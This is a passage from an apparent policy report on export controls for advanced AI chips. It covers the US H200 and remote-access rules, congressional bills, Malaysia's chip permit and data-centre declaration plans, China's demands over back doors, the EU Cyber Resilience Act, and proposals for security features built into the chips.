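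He also argues that BIS could seldom prove that a certification was knowingly false. Likely buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent have documented ties to China's armed forces or security services, yet they must promise to screen out such customers. CNAS notes that Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services. Buyers can also conceal their identity by purchasing through other companies. In 2024, for example, researchers found that Huawei had probably used Sophgo to obtain nearly 3 million chips made by TSMC.

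IAPS adds that a buyer could buy hundreds of thousands of H200s in one transaction, which would leave BIS with little to withhold afterwards. The rule lets BIS confirm certifications by any method it considers appropriate but, unlike the supercomputer safeguards, does not require the buyer to admit inspectors. Congress was adding at least $10 million to BIS's budget for enforcing AI chip controls, according to Mayer Brown.

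The rule is partly enforceable. BIS can enforce the conditions that apply before a chip leaves the United States, because a laboratory can measure the chip's performance and Nvidia's sales records can show the volume. BIS has little means of checking the conditions that depend on what happens inside China, and these include every condition on diversion and security.

The administration expected H200 sales to bring a commercial benefit that would also help national security. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in January that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Customers who build on American chips also tend to adopt American software and services, and are hard to win back once they leave.

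In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening with AI chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

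Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products, so Huawei's growth does not show that the American conditions drove buyers away. By late October an H200 server cost about three times as much on China's unofficial market as a year before, CNA reports. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export controls. Beijing held back H200 imports to reduce dependence on the United States. A more lenient American rule would therefore have done little to keep these buyers on American technology.

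But Huawei's figures also weaken the critics' case. McGuire calculated that a million H200s would add 250 per cent to the AI computing power China could install from its own chips in 2026. CNAS estimated that China would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s that year. If Huawei's shipments were mainly its better chips, McGuire and CNAS both underestimated Chinese supply, and the H200s would have mattered less than they feared.

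### The response in Congress

Before BIS wrote its rule, some members of Congress wanted stricter terms. The GAIN AI bill, championed by Senator Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia lobbied against the bill with White House support, and Congress left it out of the 2025 defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. BIS then borrowed the idea for its supply condition, but that condition relies on the exporter's assurance that no American customer will have to wait.

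Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH bill in December 2025. His version would require the government to notify Congress 30 days before licensing AI chip exports to China or six other places, much as it does for arms sales. Banks put a Senate version into the annual defence bill in July 2026, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. In September, Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to have it removed, according to a Politico story relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

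The companies had less influence after November, when Huang resigned for 11 days and senators began to question Nvidia's compliance with export controls. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include AI OVERWATCH in the final defence bill, along with separate measures on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

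Eastland reports that AI OVERWATCH would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200 is less powerful, so BIS could keep approving its sale, although Congress would see each licence first if the final text retains Mast's notice period. The bill also has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

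## The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS restricted remote access before Congress did. On 16 November 2026 it released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which limits the computing power that data centres outside the United States may rent to companies from the restricted countries. The rule took effect three days later. It also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the security standards for data centres.

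Chinese companies had been renting chips they could not buy. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive AI chips even if it operates outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy the same chips and rent them to that company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the most advanced American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mainly to Chinese demand for rented computing power, though smugglers probably took some chips on to China.

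In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual statement as a sign that US agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

### When a data centre needs a licence

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data centre that they know gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country, so a Chinese group cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

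An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. According to National Law Review, so do four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import more than twice the threshold every year without a licence. At the training speed assumed earlier, 757 H100s, the most that stay within the threshold, would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which that rule began to control a model's weights. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips for research or for running a finished model, but not enough in one place to train a leading model.

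BIS counts the computing power that restricted companies can use, not the size of the data centre. Under section 744.24, an operator can rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence but needs one to rent them 800, whether it has 2,000 H100s or 100,000.

Operators also have to add up the computing power of linked data centres, which are sites that share resources and workloads over a network as a single system. Suppose a company in Beijing rents 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP) at a European operator's data centre in Ireland and 400 (6.3 million TPP) at the same operator's data centre in Spain. If the sites are linked, the total of 14.2 million TPP exceeds the threshold, and the supplier needs a licence to send the operator more chips. If the sites work separately, each stays below the threshold.

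| Arrangement (invented) | TPP available to restricted companies | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One Beijing company rents 500 H100s in Ireland and 400 in Spain, sites not linked | 7.9 million and 6.3 million | No |
| The same, sites linked | 14.2 million | Yes |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies rent the same chips, sites linked | 7.9 million and 6.3 million, or 14.2 million together | Unclear |
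| One Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s at a single site | 9.5 million | Yes, on BIS's reading of an older control |

The unclear case arises because the rule does not settle whether an operator must add separate customers together, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out. The last case falls under a 2023 control on chips exported "for" a company from a restricted country. BIS now says this control covers any data centre, however small, where such a company uses more than half of the computing power.

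A Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It could then use each site to serve the same chatbot to a different group of users. Training one large model across all ten sites would be much harder over slow connections, and a network good enough for that might turn the sites into linked data centres.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, since chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor could therefore try to rent the same type of chip in Virginia.

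### The duty to look behind the customer

Chip exporters must now find out who their customers' customers are. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a note to section 744.24 under which the exporter is expected to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through spin-offs and restructurings.

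If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, and the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. This is a large change from 2023, when BIS told a commenter that under its rules exporters could rely on information they received in the normal course of business. A seller no longer gains anything by not asking questions. But the presumption will also apply to some honest operators, such as those whose customers hold shares through funds that do not disclose their investors.

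According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule's preamble extends the duty to computing power rented to an unrestricted company that trains or helps train a model for a restricted one, or provides a model to it. Under a literal reading, a French AI company that rents 1,000 H100s in Sweden and sells its model to a bank in Shanghai could create a licence requirement for its Swedish provider. The provider would have to know both who the French company is and who buys its products.

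These are all diversion conditions, and private companies do most of the checking. BIS sees the results only if it asks for them or investigates. Unlike the supercomputer safeguards, the rule doesn't require operators to admit American inspectors.

### Chips already installed

Under the November rule, a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one counts as a new transfer within the country and needs its own licence. If a data centre in Norway bought its chips for local customers and later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. The rule applies to anyone who holds the chips, including an operator that bought them second-hand. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this duty, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

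Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. G42 waited six months after the UAE agreement for its licence, so many operators may have to suspend service while BIS considers their applications. The requirement applies to operators that provide a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule does not define this phrase, but BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold.

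Operators that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threat would do little to deter an operator that already has all the chips it needs, unless BIS can also punish it for the unlicensed transfer.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies, for example, use to rank or suggest products and content. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a system that generates any new text, images, video or software does not qualify. It also notes a contradiction between the preamble, which gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence,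 and the regulation itself, which exempts them.

The exception depends on what the chips compute, which inspectors have found hard to check since the days of the supercomputer safeguards. An H100 that ranks videos can also train a language model. The rule requires that the chips be used only for recommendations, but a supplier's report cannot prove that they are.

### Five more countries and the Emirates

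The rule also requires a licence for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips or how few there are. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

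Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report of every transaction, listing the parties, their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Microsoft can keep filling a data centre in Malaysia with chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. American ownership does not exempt a data centre from the remote-access control, so Microsoft would still need permission to rent large amounts of the data centre's computing power to Chinese companies.

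BIS decides applications for the five countries case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it considers national security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's export controls, and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. These criteria mostly concern governments. The Thai government, for example, can help every operator in Thailand by improving the country's export controls, which an operator cannot do by improving its own security.

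Governments may also face penalties. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), from a small news site, reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or by adding organisations to the Entity List. Import restrictions could hurt industries unrelated to AI, so the threat could influence even a government with little interest in data centres. However, the export control statute covers exports, so the president would probably need a separate trade law to restrict imports.

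The UAE is in a different position from the five. In July BIS moved it into a group of favoured countries, which made more licence exceptions available, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The November rule keeps the list of approved buyers, so G42 can still receive chips without a licence until April 2027. But the remote-access control applies in every foreign country, so G42 would apparently need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

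Chinese companies could also obtain computing power by designing their own chips and having a foreign factory make them. The rule now requires a licence before a factory or packaging company hands over certain advanced chips, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. This could make American conditions harder to avoid, but it also affects companies the rule isn't aimed at. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers without approved status, because Israel is not among the places whose companies can qualify as authorised.

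### What the rescission removed

The November rule ended the doubt over the Diffusion Rule's status. It removed the country tiers, the worldwide licence requirement, the exceptions for allied countries and small orders, and the control on model weights.

It also abolished the data centre VEU programme, along with its 19 paragraphs of conditions. BIS kept its claim to authority over chips made abroad with American technology, as well as the older, general VEU programme, which was not designed for AI data centres.

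The duties that law firms describe in the November rule concern customers, owners and reports. None of them sets a security standard for buildings or networks, or requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The rule calls AI "super intelligence" throughout but contains no safety condition. The only one left in the published US rules on chip sales is the January 2026 rule's loose requirement to describe site security.

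A data centre in Poland that serves only European customers can now buy any number of AI chips without a licence or a security check. The Diffusion Rule would have capped its purchases, and better security would have been one of the requirements for exceeding the cap. The November rule is less burdensome for most buyers, but it gives them no reason to make their data centres harder to break into.

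### Could BIS put the conditions back through licences?

BIS can attach conditions to the licences it grants case by case. For example, it could approve 10,000 chips for a Malaysian operator on condition that the data centre meets the old VEU security list. Singapore and Malaysia host many of the region's data centres, so a consistent policy in just these two countries could create demand for secure equipment.

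Unlike G42's terms, that policy would have to be public for suppliers to act on it. Even then, the conditions would not apply to American cloud companies, because they need no licence in the five countries.

A safety condition might fit remote-access licences better than licences for chip sales. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 5,000 H100s in Norway to train a model. BIS could grant a licence on the condition that the developer tests whether the model can help someone make biological weapons and gives the results to the data centre's operator. If the developer refused, the operator could cut off its access the same day, which a chip seller cannot do.

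But such a policy would bind only developers from restricted countries and those working for them. An American or French developer training the same model in the same building for its own market would need no licence and face no test. Chinese developers would have good reason to call this discrimination, and some would use Huawei chips at home instead. BIS has not suggested that it wants to use licences this way.

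### The dispute over BIS's authority

For years, BIS held that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. It gave this advice in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud provider exports nothing because it sends its customer no goods, software or technology.

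Congress considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended the export control statute to the use of technology through cloud services. BIS argued for the bill, which won some support from both parties but has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new power, and doubts whether the existing statute supports every part of the November rule. The government could reply that an agency may support a bill to remove doubt, even if it believes it already has the authority.

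The rule is meant to avoid the problem by regulating the chip instead of the rental service. This works best for new shipments, because BIS has long refused licences based on the buyer's intended use of a product, and renting it to a Chinese company is one such use. The argument is a little weaker for chips already abroad, but the EAR define a transfer within a country to include a change of end use.

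BIS's legal case is weakest against data centres that were serving Chinese customers before the rule and want to continue. They are not shipping or changing anything, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition their licence would lift. BIS could still refuse to license their future purchases, which may be why the threatened penalty is export restrictions rather than a fine.

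BIS also said that its 2023 control had always covered data centres where a restricted company was the main remote user, and told companies in breach to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as a conjuring trick.

The earlier record favours the critics. In 2023 BIS told a commenter worried about rented chips that it was still working out how to respond. That would have been an odd answer if BIS had just banned the main form of renting. Its May 2025 policy was also narrower. Training a model for a Chinese company was then a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Companies that relied on those statements must now choose between reporting conduct they thought was legal and hoping that BIS does not investigate.

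A court may not settle the question soon. The export control statute exempts BIS from most of the law that companies normally use to challenge regulations, so a challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Data centres that depend on Nvidia and its competitors for their next delivery of chips also have a reason not to sue.

### First responses

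The earliest visible response is in contracts. Katten advises data centres to ban use and resale by restricted companies, and to reserve the right to audit customers, suspend their service and end their contracts. It tells lenders to add export controls to the checks they make before financing a data centre. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. That could let an operator stay below the threshold without turning any customer away.

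If operators follow this advice, the rule will create demand for customer screening and for software that tracks how much computing power each customer uses. Neither makes a data centre more secure or a model safer. But operators would already have the contractual rights to question a customer and cut it off, which a later safety condition would also need.

Morrison Foerster also expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects in industry comments. BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027, and existing data centres need their licences four weeks later. Many operators will therefore have to decide whether to keep their Chinese customers before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

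## Requirements set by importing countries

Malaysian data centres now need American permission to obtain more AI chips, but Malaysia's government does not know how many they already have. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked the United States for a list of buyers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

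Officials in an importing country can enter a data centre there, question its owner and cut off its electricity, which an exporting country's officials cannot do. Malaysia, China and the European Union have begun to set their own terms for AI hardware.

### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone moving high-performance AI chips of US origin out of or through the country would immediately need a permit (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The ministry told companies to respect international obligations "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses". The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates the rule a year later, apparently by mistake.

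The directive behind the announcement is much narrower. Malaysia relied on a section of its Strategic Trade Act that covers unlisted goods that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. An exporter must give 30 days' notice if it knows or has reason to suspect such a use, and an office in the ministry then decides whether to allow the shipment. The law firm Rahmat Lim points out in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no such suspicion need not give notice. A trader could therefore send chips to a Shanghai company for an online shopping assistant without breaching the directive, although the shipment would break US law.

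Where Malaysia's directive applies, it draws heavily on American rules. Its main chip category mirrors the one in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and an application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. A company that deliberately breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $4.9 million), and an individual faces up to ten years in prison.

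This is a diversion condition, and officials rely mostly on what exporters tell them to check it. At least one server seems to have evaded it. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre. It had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, traced the numbers to a sample it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, months after the permit rule began. Gigabyte had a written promise that the customer would not divert its servers, and did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

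The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government admits it has no specific law to stop physical re-exports of chips. This seems to conflict with the 2025 announcement, but it is consistent with the directive's wording.

### The allegations about Megaspeed

Much of the pressure on Malaysia comes from the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures repeated in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The New York Times reported that its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL.

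These remain allegations. Megaspeed denies them, says it takes its duties under US export law extremely seriously, and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped to transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". BIS did not need proof of diversion to add Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other firms to the Entity List on 23 November. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

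The Malaysian government changed course within two weeks. On 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). A day later his ministry said it had never cleared either company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported their chips. After the US listing, the ministry prepared to advise every data-centre operator not to host the listed firms, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

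Two landlords that depended on American finance acted sooner, without waiting for a Malaysian law. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February, after the American investigation began, and US banks then tightened the terms of their loans to Bridge. DayOne, a Singaporean operator that hopes to list in New York, began telling lenders on 24 November that it would end its contract with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*.

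### What a declaration can reveal

On 12 November Johari also announced a law that would make data centres declare their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government wants to know where each site is, who operates it and which large cloud companies use it. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were running. Johari told reporters that some tenants had rented space, imported chips and then re-exported them, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026).

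Malaysia's duty to declare AI chips will cover only those under US export controls. The operator of a data centre that had only Huawei chips would have nothing to declare, however powerful the models trained there. If the US lifted its controls on a type of chip, operators would presumably no longer have to declare it in Malaysia. The Digital Ministry expects to put its Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill to parliament in 2027, if the cabinet agrees.

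The deputy trade minister said that the government had told operators using chips of "five nanometres and below" to follow the US rules. That description refers to the manufacturing process, whereas the main US threshold is a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's older A100 is made with a seven-nanometre process but has a TPP of 4,992, so an operator who relied on the minister's description would overlook it.

A declaration would still be useful because officials could compare it with customs records and with the sales records they have asked Nvidia to share. If Nvidia's partners had sold 10,000 chips into Malaysia and operators declared 7,000, officials would see that 3,000 were unaccounted for. Inspectors could also use the register to find the address where chips are supposed to be.

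A declaration from a data centre operator would reveal little about who uses the chips. Many Malaysian operators offer colocation, supplying the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that such operators may have a limited view of the final user and that confidentiality agreements often bind them. Tenants' names may not reveal who controls them either. Megaspeed listed MSFusion, a firm now on the US trade blacklist, as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024. By 2026 MSFusion's sole shareholder was a Cayman Islands company, and MSFusion denies any equity link with Megaspeed, according to Lowyat.NET's *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. A useful declaration would have to name the ultimate owners.

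Electricity use is weak evidence of chip numbers. If a data centre runs 9,000 GB300s at about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, it draws 18 megawatts. Removing a rack of 72 cuts consumption by 144 kilowatts, or 0.8 per cent, and a hot afternoon or a quiet weekend can easily change it by more than that. Idle chips also use far less power than busy ones, and power use varies by model, so many different combinations of chips could produce the same electricity bill. A smuggler might never plug a rack in, in which case it would use no electricity.

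Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption to catch AI* lists varying power draw and the lack of physical audits as flaws in the plan. It calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Power figures could expose only a gross mismatch, such as an operator declaring 9,000 GB300s but drawing 2 megawatts. Most of those chips would have to be idle, in storage or gone.

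The government also wants to use the electricity figures to bill operators for capacity that they reserve but do not use, so that they stop booking power years before they need it. The billing would work even if the figures never helped catch a smuggler.

### China's demand for proof

In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a slower chip it had designed for China to comply with American export limits. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, and claimed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

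Nvidia denied that its chips contained any feature that would let someone control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that such a feature would help hackers. The regulator had offered no technical evidence in its announcement and had not said what proof it would accept.

China was asking for a security condition that would protect it from the exporter's own government. Such a condition is very hard to meet, because a laboratory cannot rule out a back door in a chip with 80 billion transistors. Nvidia could let Chinese inspectors read the firmware, the software built into the chip, but a later update might change it. The American laboratory test required by the January 2026 rule would not help much, since China has little reason to trust a laboratory that BIS can disqualify at will.

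In August 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government work, Bloomberg reported. In September China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, according to the Financial Times. The newspaper reported in October that customs teams had begun strict checks on chip shipments at major ports. They first looked for the chips that officials had told companies not to buy, and later also looked for smuggled chips that broke US export controls.

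Chinese customs officers who stop smuggled Blackwell chips are enforcing a US export rule, whatever their reasons. But China's other actions suggest that security was only part of its motive. The government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, and in 2026 it held back most of the H200s that the US had approved for export. If it had mainly been worried about back doors, it could have published a test and admitted the chips that passed.

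The suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed location checks. China's motives were mixed, but it showed that an importer can turn away chips its own companies badly want. It did so mostly through private guidance, which officials can tighten or relax without changing a law. A supplier could not design a product to satisfy such guidance.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network, including components sold separately. It was not written with AI chips in mind, but an AI chip sold on a circuit board and the server that contains it should both fall within that definition. The Act does not require an import permit, but the manufacturer must assess the product or have someone else do so, draw up the technical documents and attach the CE mark, which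 declares that the product meets EU rules.

| From | Duty |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers meet the design, update and documentation requirements; importers check that they have done so |

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. This applies even to products sold before the Act took effect, including servers already in European data centres.

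From December 2027, the design requirements prohibit manufacturers from putting a product on sale with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must have secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, and the manufacturer must normally supply security updates for at least five years. National authorities can order a manufacturer to withdraw a product. The fine for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company of Nvidia's size would be billions of euros.

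Under the Act, manufacturers can assess most products themselves. Stricter procedures apply to listed categories such as firewalls and processors with security-related functions, but an AI chip's core function is calculation, so it probably belongs in the ordinary class. Two gaps matter more for AI. Hardware sold in the EU before 11 December 2027 is exempt from the design requirements unless someone substantially modifies it, and this covers everything that data centres install during the current building boom. The Act may also not cover a cloud company that designs chips only for its own data centres, because it does not place them on the market.

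The Act imposes a security condition on the product. It does not restrict who may use the chips or regulate the models trained on them. A compliant server can still be stolen, and data-centre operators have separate duties under the EU's NIS2 directive to secure their buildings against theft.

The Act, though, gives manufacturers a much clearer signal of demand than anything in the Gulf agreements. They had three years' notice, a published text and a known penalty. It is too early to know how AI chipmakers will respond, but a company that sells the same server everywhere has little reason to make a less secure version for other markets.

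### Supply, independence and consumers

Malaysia wants to keep its supply of American chips. Data centres accounted for $30 billion of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the total, according to The Jakarta Post. Even before the November rule, bankers said about half of the financing deals for new data centres in Malaysia had stalled, as Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. BIS considers a government's export controls and cooperation when deciding on licences, so Malaysia has good reason to tighten its conditions against diversion. Requiring stricter locks or model tests would not help with licensing and might drive investors to Thailand or Indonesia.

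China wants to depend less on American chips, so it can set strict conditions that a seller may never be able to meet. If Nvidia refuses them, Huawei gets the order. However, the conditions do not improve the security of data centres that use Chinese chips, and they would lose their purpose if Nvidia left the market.

The EU wrote the Cyber Resilience Act because buyers of connected products could not easily tell which were secure. That reason justifies a lasting standard that applies equally to European, American and Chinese manufacturers. It does not extend naturally to the dangers of AI models, which the EU regulates under a separate law, the AI Act.

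### What would make a declaration a standard

To enforce safety standards, a country that already counts its AI chips would also need to attach a condition to the permit, appoint an inspector and set a penalty for violations. Malaysia could still add these provisions to its bill, which has not yet gone to parliament.

The bill could make permission to import controlled chips depend on meeting a named security standard, such as the list that BIS abolished in November. The operator would register each chip's serial number and ask permission before moving it. The current permit rule applies only when chips leave the country, and by then a smuggler has little reason to apply.

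Inspectors could then check chips against the register. In the hypothetical data centre with 9,000 chips, the loss of one rack barely changed the electricity bill. But if inspectors asked to see 300 chips picked at random from the register, they would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. A team that visited one site a week could inspect all 55 working data centres in just over a year. Checking locks and networks takes more skill, and Malaysia would have to train assessors or accredit private ones.

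The current fine of $4.9 million is about a thousandth of what Megaspeed's affiliates spent on Nvidia hardware. The threat of prison might deter a director who lives in Malaysia, but not one who has left. Refusing all further imports would probably work better against a company that plans to grow, and the government could also disconnect a data centre that kept inspectors out.

A safety condition would have to apply to the developers who rent computing power in data centres. Malaysia could require anyone who trains a model above a certain size in the country to test it for dangerous capabilities, and forbid operators to rent computing power to developers who refuse. The closest proposal under discussion is a duty to report incidents. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave the example of a flooded data centre. Parliament could extend that duty to cover stolen model weights or a failed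 safety test. A Malaysian rule of this kind would also bind American developers in Johor, whom the US rules on remote access do not cover.

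## Security features built into the chip as a condition of sale

Malaysian officials hope to find missing chips by comparing declarations with customs records and electricity bills. Chipmakers could make better evidence available by building in features that verify a chip's location and the software it runs. If a government offered easier export terms for chips with these features, the incentive would apply to a few chipmakers rather than thousands of data centres.

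This could make a standard much cheaper to adopt. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a feature costs $50 million to develop. Spread over 2 million chips, the number of H200s that CNAS thinks Nvidia has sold, that cost adds $25 to each. The small operator in the earlier example gave up on 2,000 chips because its security upgrade would have cost $25 million. The chip feature would cost that operator $50,000, although it would not secure the building.

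### Easier terms for certified chips

The most detailed version of this idea is *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a chapter by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress in rebuilding.tech's Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook. Burga argues that BIS should restrict chips less if they are hard to smuggle or misuse, and that it should announce in advance which properties would earn looser restrictions, so that companies have a reason to develop them.

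The proposal would have amended the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, which let one buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga wanted to cut this to 200 in countries that BIS trusted less or suspected of passing chips on. The proposal listed India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and two groups of countries to which BIS already restricted exports over national security and missile technology. Buyers there could still have imported 1,700 chips a year if BIS had certified the chip model as "High Security".

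To get the certificate, a chipmaker would have to show either that BIS could regularly verify that the chip had not reached a forbidden country, or that the chip would become much less useful for forbidden work, such as training certain advanced models. Either feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it. Chipmakers could apply using location checks 60 days after the rule came out, and using limits on use ten months after. One certificate would cover every identical chip, and BIS could revoke it if someone found a way around the protection.

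At Burga's price of $25,000 per H100, certification would have let a chipmaker sell each such buyer up to $37.5 million more in chips a year without a licence. The lower cap on uncertified chips would have done less on its own to stop smuggling. A smuggler who wanted 17,000 uncertified chips would have needed 85 shell companies instead of ten. At $5,000 each, the 85 companies would cost $425,000, a thousandth of the value of the chips, though 85 new customers would be harder to hide than ten.

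Burga would not relax controls on China or Russia in return for these features, because a determined state that had the chips might defeat them. The proposal was safer for other countries because it only tightened the existing rules, so smugglers would be no better off than before if the features failed.

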